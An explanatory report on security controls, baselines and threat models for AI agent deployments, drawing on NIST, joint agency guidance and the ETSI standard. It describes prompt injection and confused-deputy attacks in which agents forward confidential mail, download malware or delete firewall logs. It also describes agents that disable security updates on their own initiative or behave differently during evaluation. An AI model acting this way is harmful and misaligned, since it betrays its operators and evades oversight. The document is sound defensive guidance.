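# Security controls and threat models for AI agent deployments

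## What an AI agent deployment is, and what controls and threat models do

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions through software tools to pursue a goal. While a chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, an agent can look the invoice up, pay it and write to the supplier. To do so, it needs access to the organisation's systems. Agent security is mostly concerned with the harm this access can lead to, whether through an attacker, a careless configuration or the actions the model chooses to reach its goal.

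The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the US government's technical security guidance. US guidance takes its working definition of an agent system from NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Under this definition, an agent system has at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. It may also have several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. NIST limited its request to agents that can "affect external state", meaning they can make lasting changes outside the agent system. The request did not cover ordinary chatbots or systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer.

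*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), repeats the same definition almost word for word but calls the systems "SI agents". On 29 September, President Trump had ordered executive agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new term implies no level of capability. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*, the day after the order, that it borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so it covers the same systems, and that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The technology industry means something else by the one-word "superintelligence", typically a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) pointed out in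 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She also found agencies using both terms on the same web page. NIST has left its older publications unaltered, so anyone who follows a subject from 2025 into late 2026 will find the same thing under both names.

### One request, from start to finish

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which describes an agent's components. The model takes in text and produces text, and the other components let it act. The operator's instructions set its role and limits. Memory holds notes from earlier steps or sessions. Data sources, such as a mailbox, a document store or web search, supply text on demand. Tools are functions the agent can call, and credentials (keys, tokens,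 accounts) make other systems accept those calls. The surrounding software assembles the model's input, reads its output and, when the output has the form of a tool call, runs the call.

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to move Thursday's meeting with a supplier to next week and to let the supplier know.

1. The surrounding software builds the model's input out of the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any saved notes and the employee's sentence. If a third party wrote one of the tool descriptions, outside text has already entered.
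2. The model produces a call to the calendar tool. The software runs it with a stored credential and adds the result to the input. The supplier may have written the notes attached to the meeting, so **outside text enters** here.
3. The model calls the mail search to find the thread about the meeting. **Outside text enters** again, and through a wider opening, since anyone who knows the address can put text into a mailbox.
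4. The model picks a new time and calls the calendar tool to change the entry. **An action leaves**: something outside the agent is now different.
5. The model calls the email sender. **An action leaves** the organisation altogether, and the employee may have no way to take it back.
6. The software saves a note about the supplier's preferences. Words that came in at step 3 can now turn up in the model's input next month.

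The employee typed one sentence, but the model worked from text by perhaps four or five writers. An outside attacker who wants to misuse this assistant needs a way to get text into it and a way for it to act, and its ordinary job provides both. Reading and acting are also harder to separate than the list suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a compromised agent can use its tools to send data out unnoticed, and a tool that appears only to fetch information may be enough for that.

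### Controls, baselines and threat models

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence the system or take something from it. For the office assistant, these include the mailbox, calendar notes, memory, tool descriptions and stored credentials. The six agencies observe that every component added to an agent widens this surface.

A control is a safeguard that an organisation must or should have. It can be technical, like a rule that the email tool sends only to known addresses, or organisational, like naming the person responsible for the agent's mistakes. Security bodies publish control baselines so that organisations don't have to choose from hundreds of controls for each new system. A baseline is the starting set of controls for a system of a given impact level, which is how much harm would follow if the system failed or leaked. An overlay adjusts the baseline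 for one kind of technology or use. NIST's catalogue of controls is SP 800-53, and NIST plans separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents as part of its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*.

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a particular system, through whom or what, and with what effect. For the office assistant, one entry might describe an outsider sending an email containing instructions, which the model follows by forwarding confidential messages to the outsider. To prevent this, the operator could confine the mail search to the thread in question, remove the forwarding function, or have a person confirm any message to a new address. The entry also shows that a stronger password for the employee would not help, because the attacker never logs in.

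The "through whom or what" part needs more care with agents than with most software. In its January request, NIST separated out the risks of having a machine-learning model inside the system. An attacker may feed the model hostile data, during training or in use. Someone may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model may also cause harm without any tampering, by pursuing its goal in a way its operator did not intend. A filter on incoming email helps against hostile messages but does not address this last risk. To address it, the operator has to limit what the agent can do, regardless of why it acts, or monitor what it does.

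An organisation can choose a baseline by asking how bad a failure would be, with little thought about its cause, whereas a threat model describes how the failure could happen. An organisation that only works through a baseline can implement every control and still leave an agent's mailbox open to attack. One that only models threats may miss the ones it didn't imagine. That is a real weakness in a young field, where the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the relevant standards as immature. They advise operators to model threats while planning a deployment, using published lists of agent risks, and to base their test scenarios on the threat models.

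### Least privilege and least functionality

Much of the guidance on agents applies two older ideas that are easily confused. One is least privilege, which means giving a user or process only the access its task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in a 1975 tutorial paper, on a page that Levchenko (2017) showed to computer security students in *Principles*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact, so fewer programs need an audit when someone suspects misuse. Control AC-6 in SP 800-53 applies the principle in federal practice and extends it to processes that act on behalf of users, which fairly describes an agent.

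Least functionality limits what a system can do at all. Control CM-7 requires an organisation to configure a system so that it provides only the capabilities its mission needs, and to prohibit or restrict other functions, ports, protocols, software and services.

A calendar bot shows the difference between least privilege and least functionality. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe one whose permissions are too broad because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Least privilege would keep the calendar function but limit its access to that person's meetings. Now suppose the bot's software package also included a web browser and a tool for running code. Least functionality would remove both, and the code tool's permissions would no longer matter. The six agencies' advice to restrict an agent to an approved list of tools also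 supports least functionality, as does the recommendation by NIST, NSA and CISA to limit network access to a strict list of permitted destinations where possible.

Two other principles on that 1975 page apply directly to agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it, which is how every list of permitted tools works. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object for authority, and being suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. The six agencies describe an imagined customer-support agent that reuses results in this way, relying on authorisation decisions stored at start-up. An attacker compromises one of its components and uses the old permissions to reach account functions that should have needed a fresh check.

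Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because it requires knowing which privileges are "necessary to complete the job". In 1975 a program's job was mostly knowable in advance, but an agent works out the steps as it goes. The six agencies list handling underspecified objectives among the features that distinguish agents.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. It is possible because the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email all arrive in the same input, and the model has to infer, sometimes wrongly, which text it should obey. The injection is indirect when the text comes through a document, web page or tool result, as it would at steps 2 and 3 above. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that targets an agent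 monitoring a mailbox and gets it to download malicious software.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone gets to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an agent installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and, in the same request, to clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both. It has permission to delete the logs, which the insider lacks, and nothing in the system checks whose request it is carrying out.

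The insider asked the agent directly, without planting instructions in a document or web page. Prompt injection concerns how an instruction reaches the agent, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose authority the agent uses to carry it out. The two often occur together, but distinguishing them is useful because they have different remedies. Better filtering of incoming text might stop the phishing email, but it would probably have let the insider's polite request through. The remedy for that request is to tie the agent's permissions to those of the person asking.

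That requires a system to identify who is making a request. In security engineering, a principal is an identity to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls it "the unit of accountability in a computer system". In the patching scenario, the insider and the agent are different principals, and a log that records only the agent's name will look normal.

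### Which documents bind whom

Very little of the guidance written specifically for agents is compulsory. The main binding requirement predates agents. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and the federal standard FIPS 200, United States agencies must select controls from SP 800-53 for their own information systems, except national security systems. Contractors who run such systems for agencies must do the same. These controls apply to an agent inside a federal system as they do to any other software. A private company with no federal work can choose whether to adopt SP 800-53, though a customer may require it by contract.

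NIST describes its planned overlays as guidelines. The ten practices of October 2026 are explicitly voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA address them mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, but add that they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. The six-agency guidance also consists of recommendations, some of them strict, such as never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many commercial deployments would not meet the second of these, and the guidance sets no penalty for that.

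These documents reflect different views of what an agent is. One view is that an agent is software, and should be secured by building it well. Another is that it is an information system to bring under existing controls; the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners lean towards this view when they call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems". A third, found in agent-specific risk lists, is that an agent is a new kind of thing with threats of its own. A fourth is that the model is a component that cannot enforce its own limits, so something outside it must allow or refuse each action. The October 2026 practices treat the agent as a possible source of incidents, because it may break its operator's limits even when no attacker has told it to.

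## Secure development guidance: agents as software

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that an agent is software that runs on hardware, communicates over networks and relies on other digital services, so it faces many of the same threats as any IT system. For example, an attacker could get into the office assistant's mailbox by stealing a stored token or exploiting an unpatched library, without knowing anything about language models.

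The agencies' scenarios support this argument. In one, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits its access and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the logged actions look like a trusted agent's normal work. Much of the attack would probably have worked just as well against an ordinary script using the same account. Narrower permissions and regular reviews, both established practices, would have limited the damage in either case.

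Treating agents as software is also practical, because most organisations of any size already have people who manage accounts, apply patches, watch logs and respond to incidents. Data moves constantly between an agent's model and the ordinary systems around it, so a separate AI security team would have to split responsibility for that traffic with existing staff. The agencies add that autonomy can amplify conventional weaknesses. An account with too many permissions is more dangerous when an agent uses it all day unsupervised, so established security practices matter more for agents than for most software.

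This is a strong argument about where agent security belongs in an organisation, but it doesn't show that methods for securing ordinary software will also work on a model. The agencies' remarks on testing suggest they have doubts about that.

### The Secure Software Development Framework

NIST's general guidance on building software is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which it publishes as SP 800-218. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, the final version of 2022, sorted its practices into four groups:

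- **Prepare the Organization** covers security requirements, roles, training and the protection of the environments in which developers work.
- **Protect the Software** covers guarding code against tampering and theft, and giving buyers a way to check that a release is genuine.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software** covers design, coding, review, testing and default settings.
- **Respond to Vulnerabilities** covers finding flaws after release, fixing them and tracing their causes so that they don't come back.

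Each practice breaks down into tasks, with examples and references to other standards. The framework describes outcomes and leaves the methods to the organisation.

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata et al., 2025) is a draft revision that responds to an executive order of June 2025. It adds one practice on improving the development process over time and another on robust and reliable updates. NIST released this first public draft on 17 December 2025 and opened it for comment until 30 January 2026. NIST's SSDF project page, last updated on 13 April 2026, still lists version 1.1 as the final version.

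The framework fits agents better than its age suggests, partly because it defines vulnerabilities broadly. Booth and colleagues include coding errors, poor configuration settings, incorrect trust assumptions and outdated risk analysis. A calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings has a configuration weakness. An assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email has an incorrect trust assumption, even if all its code works as the programmer intended.

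The framework also gives buyers and sellers a shared vocabulary, which is useful because many organisations will buy agents rather than build them. A buyer can write SSDF tasks into a contract and ask the supplier to attest that it performs them. Where several companies provide parts of a service, Booth and colleagues recommend an agreement on who is responsible for each task. For an agent, those companies might be a model developer, a cloud host and the makers of several tools.

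### What the AI profile adds, and where it stops

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) adapt the framework to AI in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which NIST numbers SP 800-218A. It is a "community profile", a version of the framework with additions for one kind of use, and readers have to use it alongside the original. Its intended readers are companies that produce models, companies that build software on top of them and organisations that acquire the result.

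The main reason given for a separate profile is that AI blurs the boundary between a system's code and its data. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can read the code to find out what the program will do with its data. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers learned from training data. Someone who tampers with that data can therefore change what the system does without touching its code. Users also control the system in plain language, which makes prompt injection possible.

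Of the profile's 48 tasks, six are new. One asks developers to monitor development environments continuously, and the others protect data and weights:

- Developers protect the data they use for training, testing and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) from unauthorised access and changes.
- They protect the weights in the same way and store them apart from that data. Depending on the risk, they might add encryption, require several people to authorise access or keep the weights on machines with no network connection.
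- They check data for signs of poisoning, which is the planting of malicious examples, before they use it.
- They track where data came from, and record which data has no known origin.
- They include hostile examples in training and testing so that the model copes better with attacks.

The profile also adds recommendations to many of the older tasks. Under access control, for example, Booth and colleagues suggest developers consider preventing all human access to the weights. Under secure coding, they recommend logging and validating every input and output, cleaning or discarding those with problems, and encoding them so that they can't run as unauthorised code. This last recommendation applies directly to the software that runs an agent's tool calls.

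Most of the new tasks concern what happens before anyone uses the model. They would help protect against backdoors planted in training and theft of the weights. An organisation that rents a model over the internet can't carry out these tasks and can only ask its supplier about them.

The profile covers sourcing data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and integrating them into other software. It excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, and this limit matters more for agents than for any other kind. All six steps of the office assistant's request, from building the input to saving the note, happen during operation. The profile is therefore useful to a developer writing the connection between the model and the calendar, but it offers almost no help to an employer deciding whether the assistant may email strangers. Default settings are a missed opportunity, since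 they determine which tools are on when a customer first installs an agent. They are within the profile's scope, but it adds only a note about when to document them.

Booth and colleagues recommend setting criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. They also suggest being ready to stop using the model at any time and continue by other means. This could be demanding for an organisation whose agent has taken over a person's work, because someone must still know how to do that work.

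The guidance acknowledges limits to what secure development can currently guarantee. It describes AI development as more an art than an exact science and notes that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly. It recommends following secure practices wherever possible and documenting the parts those practices don't cover. For most agents, that documentation would start with the model itself.

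### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cover the stages that NIST's profile excludes. They divide the risks of agents into five categories.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access, or from letting someone steal or imitate its identity. Design and configuration risks include unvetted third-party components, poor separation between systems, and permission checks that happen only at start-up, as with the customer-support agent. Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something harmful or unexpected. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. For example, an attacker may publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's,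 and agents are more likely to choose a tool with a persuasive description. Accountability risks arise because it can be hard to work out afterwards what happened and why. Logs can be huge and repetitive, and the same prompt can lead to different actions.

These categories are a useful reminder of what to check, but they mix causes with consequences. Privilege and configuration cover weaknesses in a system, while accountability covers what an investigator lacks after a failure. The behaviour category includes both the agent that disables updates through its own reasoning and the agent that an attacker manipulates through prompt injection, so a team that records a "behaviour risk" still has to establish whether an attacker is involved. The agencies illustrate the categories with invented scenarios and give no figures on how often such failures occur.

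Their recommendations are grouped into four phases: design, development, deployment and operation. The design advice is mainly for developers, the development advice is for developers and vendors, and the rest is for vendors and operators.

In design, developers should rank sources of instruction so that the operator's rules take priority, build in points where a person can intervene and give each agent its own identity. In development, they should filter inputs, test the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage), keep a registry of trusted components and prevent agents from changing their own privileges. In deployment, the agencies want operators to model threats, increase an agent's access in stages, keep it away from systems it doesn't need and prevent it from writing to the logs. Once the agent is running, operators should monitor it continuously, check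 its outputs, require human approval for high-impact actions and manage credentials tightly.

Appendix A of the joint guidance lists 18 cyber security prerequisites that an organisation should meet before implementing agents, all under design and development. Most are good practice for any software: strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when a job ends, supply chain checks and tested incident response plans. One item refers developers to the NIST framework, SP 800-218, so the joint guidance builds on that framework and extends it to cover agents in use.

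The six agencies also set a prerequisite that is much harder to meet, which is that organisations use only components their owner fully understands, including any outside effects the components may trigger. Taken literally, this would rule out the language model at the centre of the agent, given what NIST concedes about inspecting models. The agencies presumably don't intend that, since the rest of their guidance would then have no purpose. They more likely carried a sensible rule over from conventional software without adjusting it.

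### How far "low-risk and non-sensitive" reaches

The agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks but don't define either term. They do recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Even the office assistant may not qualify, since moving a meeting is easy to undo but emailing a supplier is not, and most company mailboxes contain something sensitive.

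The advice is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the document. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners open by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, supporting mission-critical work. Later they recommend fresh credentials for high-impact actions, and both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes ones. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would seldom need these controls.

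The restriction may be a firm limit, with the later controls meant for organisations that will ignore it, or it may be a starting point. The second reading fits the agencies' advice to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks and to expand access and autonomy in stages. The conclusion of the guidance also favours this reading, since it ties caution to the period before security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. However, the agencies don't describe what would count as mature, so a reader can't tell when the restriction should loosen. They also suggest considering whether the organisation could simplify or drop a repetitive task before handing it to an agent.

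### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles for organisations to follow from a system's design to its disposal. The government gave the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the 13 principles and most of the wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

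The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received 123 responses to its consultation and reported that 80% of respondents supported its plan. This is evidence that the industry finds the principles acceptable, which is useful for a voluntary code, but it doesn't show whether they prevent attacks.

Both the joint guidance and the UK government's code advise organisations to begin with ordinary software security and add to it. They differ mainly over how much attention to give the additions. The government justifies a separate code for AI by saying that AI has "distinct differences to software", such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* likewise describes ETSI as treating AI as a distinct category of technology. However, the government also tells readers to regard its AI code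 as an addendum to its code of practice for software.

ETSI's standard separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and ETSI has published a companion specification for assessing conformance. This makes the standard easier to audit against than the joint guidance. Several provisions apply to agents, even though ETSI wrote them for AI systems in general.

| Provision | Status | What it would mean for the office assistant |
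|---|---|---|
| Permissions on other systems (5.1.2-6) | Shall | It gets only the mailbox and calendar access it needs, and someone assesses the risk |
| Superfluous functions (5.1.3-1.2) | Shall | The developer manages the risk of features that scheduling doesn't use, such as image input |
| Capability for human oversight (5.1.4-1) | Should | A person can oversee what it does |
| Oversight as a risk control (5.1.4-3) | Shall | If safety depends on a person's approval, the developer or operator builds and verifies technical measures to support it |
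| Logging (5.4.2-1) | Shall | The operator records the system's actions and the employee's |
| Log analysis (5.4.2-2) | Should | The operator checks the records for unexpected behaviour |

The provision on permissions is the principle of least privilege, and the one on superfluous functions is close to least functionality. The last two rows are less reassuring, because an operator could keep the required logs without anyone reading them, and those logs may be the only trace of an attack through an agent.

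ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about AI security threats the developers can't resolve, so that operators can include them in their own threat models. In the case of prompt injection, a developer who can't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in an email would have to tell the operator, and the operator would have to warn users.

The ETSI standard defines an AI system by its outputs, such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, and its list of terms has no entry for an agent or a tool. The list mentions actions only in a note to the definition of a prediction. An auditor can apply the provision on permissions to an agent without much difficulty, but the standard is less useful for an agent that passes a task to another agent or decides which tool to call next.

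### Where the software view strains

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners raise the most serious problems with their own position, including that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. They say little there about why, but their risk categories suggest some reasons. A permission check based on a fixed role may miss the context of a decision that an agent makes as it works. An agent can also act faster than a person can review, or create sub-agents that its operator doesn't see. Company rules for staff generally assume that employees work at human speed and can explain their decisions afterwards.

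Testing is a deeper problem because secure development depends on it so heavily. Developers can usually repeat a test of ordinary software and expect the same result. The six agencies report that evaluations of agents may change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and capture only part of real conditions. They conclude that these gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They also warn that an agent may behave differently during evaluation, so even consistent results may not predict how it will behave in deployment.

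Repair is also difficult. Under the NIST framework, developers should find the root cause of a flaw, fix it and then look for similar flaws. That is still good advice for the software around the model, where a programmer can correct a faulty permission check and confirm the fix. When a model follows an instruction hidden in a web page, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining could reduce the problem, but Booth and colleagues note that rebuilding a model can take considerable time and money, and they recommend testing again after each retraining. The agencies say that input controls, a main line of defence, only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

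The agencies consider traditional component-by-component analysis insufficient for agents because the risk often lies in how the parts interact. For example, the office assistant's mail search and email sender could each work perfectly and still be dangerous together. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in a whole system, including the people in it, and a related method for investigating incidents.

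This is compatible with the view that agents belong inside established security practice, because system-wide hazard analysis is also an established method. But it means that following secure development guidance gives an organisation reasonable confidence in the accounts, connections and code around the model, and much less in how the model will respond to unexpected input.

### What to do first

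These documents are weakest at helping a security team with limited time decide which practices matter most. The draft SSDF by Booth and colleagues states that its practices are not in order of priority. The AI profile rates its tasks, but it gives 21 of the 48 the highest rating, and those ratings concern model development.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list more than a hundred recommended practices across their four phases, without ranking them. They repeatedly recommend limiting an agent's privileges. They also propose agents that prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, trust scores that fall when an agent behaves oddly, and redundant agents that check each other's work. A small company could review an agent's permissions this week, but the other measures may require tools it can't easily buy, and the agencies acknowledge gaps in the available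 tooling.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, has produced a more usable version. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It recommends starting with tightly bounded pilots, and says an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. This test is more realistic than Appendix A's demand for fully understood components, because an organisation can follow what an agent does without being able to explain the model's inner workings.

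The NCSC adds eight practices, including least privilege, monitoring, threat modelling and planning for incidents. They only loosely match the ETSI standard, although Infosecurity Magazine presents them as practices the standard defines. For example, the advice to avoid long-lived credentials appears in the joint guidance's appendix but has no counterpart in ETSI's provisions.

The agencies' doubts about evaluation suggest an order for the longer list. Limits on access should come first, because they reduce the damage whatever its cause, and an administrator can check them without predicting what the model will do. Logs that the agent can't alter and a reliable way to stop it would come next. Input filters and adversarial training are worth having, but would come last because organisations can't yet reliably measure how well they work. For the office assistant, that means restricting the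 mail search and permitted recipients before paying for a better filter for incoming email.

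## Federal control baselines and the overlays planned for agents

United States federal agencies must start from a required set of security controls, whereas companies can choose which protections to put in place first. Before using an AI agent, an agency must apply controls from SP 800-53 to it, and a senior official must accept the remaining risk. These controls were mostly written for other kinds of software. The current baselines date from 2020, and NIST (2020) last updated them on 10 December that year.

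### From impact level to authorisation

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) contains the baselines and the rules for adjusting them. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and Circular A-130, a policy of the White House Office of Management and Budget, both require a minimum set of controls.

Suppose an agency wants to give its staff the office assistant described earlier.

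1. The agency categorises the system. It rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause as low, moderate or high. The highest of these ratings becomes the impact level of the whole system. If a leak from the mailbox could do moderate harm and no rating is high, the assistant is a moderate-impact system, even if nobody would much mind an outage.
2. It takes the baseline for that impact level.
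3. It tailors the baseline. It can remove controls that don't apply, replace ones it can't implement and add others. It also fills in the blanks that many controls contain, such as how often someone must review privileges. Officials have to approve a written reason for each removal. The assistant can inherit controls that the agency already runs centrally, such as a login service.
4. Assessors check whether the controls work. At moderate and high impact, the assessors have to be independent.
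5. An authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and takes responsibility for the system's operation.
6. The agency monitors the controls and the risk for as long as the system runs.

Assessment, authorisation and monitoring are in all three baselines, so even a low-impact agent needs a senior official to answer for it.

Categorisation is probably the easiest step to get wrong with an agent. NIST bases it on the information a system processes, stores or transmits, but much of the harm an agent can do depends on what it can change in other systems. An agency might rate a scheduling assistant as low-impact because calendars are rarely sensitive, and overlook its ability to send mail in an official's name. A careful reading of the rules should prevent this, since an agent that can write to another system is processing that system's information. But the result depends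 on where the agency draws the system boundary, and a hurried team has an incentive to draw it narrowly.

A less obvious problem with tailoring is that it can remove controls an agent needs. NIST lists some controls as supporting only one of the three security objectives, and lets an agency downgrade or drop them if its rating for that objective is low. The agency must have a risk assessment to support the change, and the change must not weaken protection for security-relevant information. Input validation, SI-10, is listed as supporting only integrity. That is reasonable for a database, where bad input mostly corrupts records. For an agent, however, hostile input can also cause a leak, as when instructions in an email cause the office assistant to forward confidential messages. An agency that rated confidentiality as moderate and integrity as low could therefore drop SI-10 even though its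 agent needs it to protect confidentiality.

### What each baseline contains

The baselines draw on NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which divides controls into families such as access control (AC) and supply chain risk management (SR). Many controls have numbered enhancements, which strengthen the basic requirement. The table shows where SP 800-53B places the controls that matter most for agents.

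| Control | Requirement in brief | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | "Enforce approved authorizations for logical access" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Enforce authorisations for "controlling the flow of information" | No | Yes | Yes, and stops encrypted data bypassing the checks |
| AC-5, separation of duties | "Identify and document" duties that different people must hold | No | Yes | Yes |
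| AC-6, least privilege | Only accesses "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks" | No | Yes, with six enhancements | Yes, with seven |
| CM-7, least functionality | Only the capabilities the mission needs | Yes | Yes, with three enhancements | Yes, with the same three |
| IA-9, service identification and authentication | Services prove their identity before they communicate | No | No | No |
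| AU-2, event logging | Decide which events the system logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at the system's edges | Yes | Yes, and refuses connections by default | Yes, and fails securely |
| SI-10, input validation | Check that inputs are valid | No | Yes | Yes |
| SR family, supply chain | Manage risks from suppliers and components | Most basic controls | Adds supplier reviews | Adds tamper protection |
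| IR-4, incident handling | Prepare for, contain and recover from incidents | Yes | Yes, with automated support | Yes, with a dedicated team |

AC-3 does not make up for the absence of AC-6 from the low baseline, because it only requires a system to enforce whatever access the agency has approved. If the agency has approved a calendar bot to read everyone's meetings, the bot complies with AC-3 when it does so. AC-6 would require the agency to narrow that approval. A low-impact agent can therefore satisfy its baseline while holding far more access than it needs, although the agency can add AC-6 through tailoring.

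CM-7 applies at low impact. At moderate impact, NIST adds a periodic review of what is enabled, a mechanism to block programs that violate policy, and a list of authorised software, with all other software forbidden. The list suits agents well if the agency counts each tool as software, but it may miss a tool that is only a connection to a third party's service.

NIST explains that AC-4 governs where information may travel, in contrast to who may access it. The office assistant may have good reason both to read an internal message and to write to a supplier, so access permissions alone can't stop it from passing the message's contents to the supplier. An agency could use AC-4 to prevent that, but this is hard in practice. One enhancement relies on labels attached to the information, but when a model summarises a confidential message, the label doesn't automatically pass to the summary. Most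 of the other enhancements are for transfers between separate security domains, and NIST warns that ordinary commercial products generally lack these more advanced capabilities.

AC-5 covers the duties of "individuals", which leaves it unclear how to count an agent. Its purpose is to make abuse difficult without collusion, for instance by keeping the people who administer access away from the audit records. The imagined patching agent that could also clear firewall logs combined two duties of this kind. The control's discussion text refers to dividing functions among "individuals or roles", so an agency can apply AC-5 to agents without stretching it much. It would have to treat the agent as holding a role and not assign it a second role that conflicts with the first.

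### Controls that no baseline selects

The catalogue covers agents better than the baselines do. The clearest example is IA-9, the control for identifying which service is calling which. Systems that run agents need it because agents spend much of their time calling tools, and sometimes other agents, but NIST assigns it to no baseline. The baselines include identification controls for people at every impact level and for devices at moderate and high impact.

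AC-6(8), which is also missing from every baseline, prevents software the organisation specifies from running with higher privileges than the person using it. NIST explains that software with higher privileges than its users may indirectly give them more privileges than the organisation assigned. This nearly describes the confused deputy, and the insider who asked the patching agent to delete logs.

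The same is true of controls that require two people to authorise an action (AC-3(2)), prevent data from leaving (SC-7(10)), limit how long a process can run without supervision (SI-7(16)) and disable a system automatically during an incident (IR-4(5)). No baseline requires developers to do threat modelling (SA-11(2)), and only the high-impact baseline requires penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. No baseline includes the supply chain family's control on provenance (SR-4), which would cover where a model or a third-party tool came from.

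These omissions made sense for the systems NIST had in mind. Two-person approval, for example, would be a nuisance in most office software. But an agency that deploys an agent with an unmodified baseline, even the high one, will lack several protections already in the catalogue.

NIST states that its control baselines don't address insider threats, and that organisations facing such threats will likely need additional controls. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions uses valid credentials from inside the system, as a disloyal employee would. An agency that deploys agents could therefore reasonably add insider-threat controls, even if it trusts all its staff.

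### Cloud suppliers and FedRAMP

An agency that rents an agent as a cloud service can't implement many of these controls itself. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the cloud supplier goes through a security assessment based on SP 800-53. Agencies can reuse the results when they make their own authorisation decisions, so the supplier doesn't have to repeat the assessment for every customer.

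Individual agencies also extend their rules to suppliers. The U.S. Department of Education (2023), for example, applies its access control standards to outsourced and cloud-based services and requires contractors and external service providers to comply with them.

FedRAMP appears to leave the same gap at low impact. A listing by the cloud management company Cloudaware shows AC-4, AC-5 and AC-6 as requirements for moderate and high systems only. It also shows that FedRAMP is stricter than SP 800-53B in places. For example, FedRAMP's moderate baseline requires separating different information flows, an enhancement of AC-4 that SP 800-53B leaves out of every baseline.

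A supplier's authorisation covers only some of the controls an agent needs. The supplier can show that it stores credentials safely and keeps customers apart, but the agency must decide whose mail the office assistant should read and whether the assistant may write to strangers. NIST makes system owners and authorising officials responsible for judging whether the controls they inherit give enough protection. An official who checks only an agent's FedRAMP authorisation would miss the settings that determine most of the risk.

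### The overlay project

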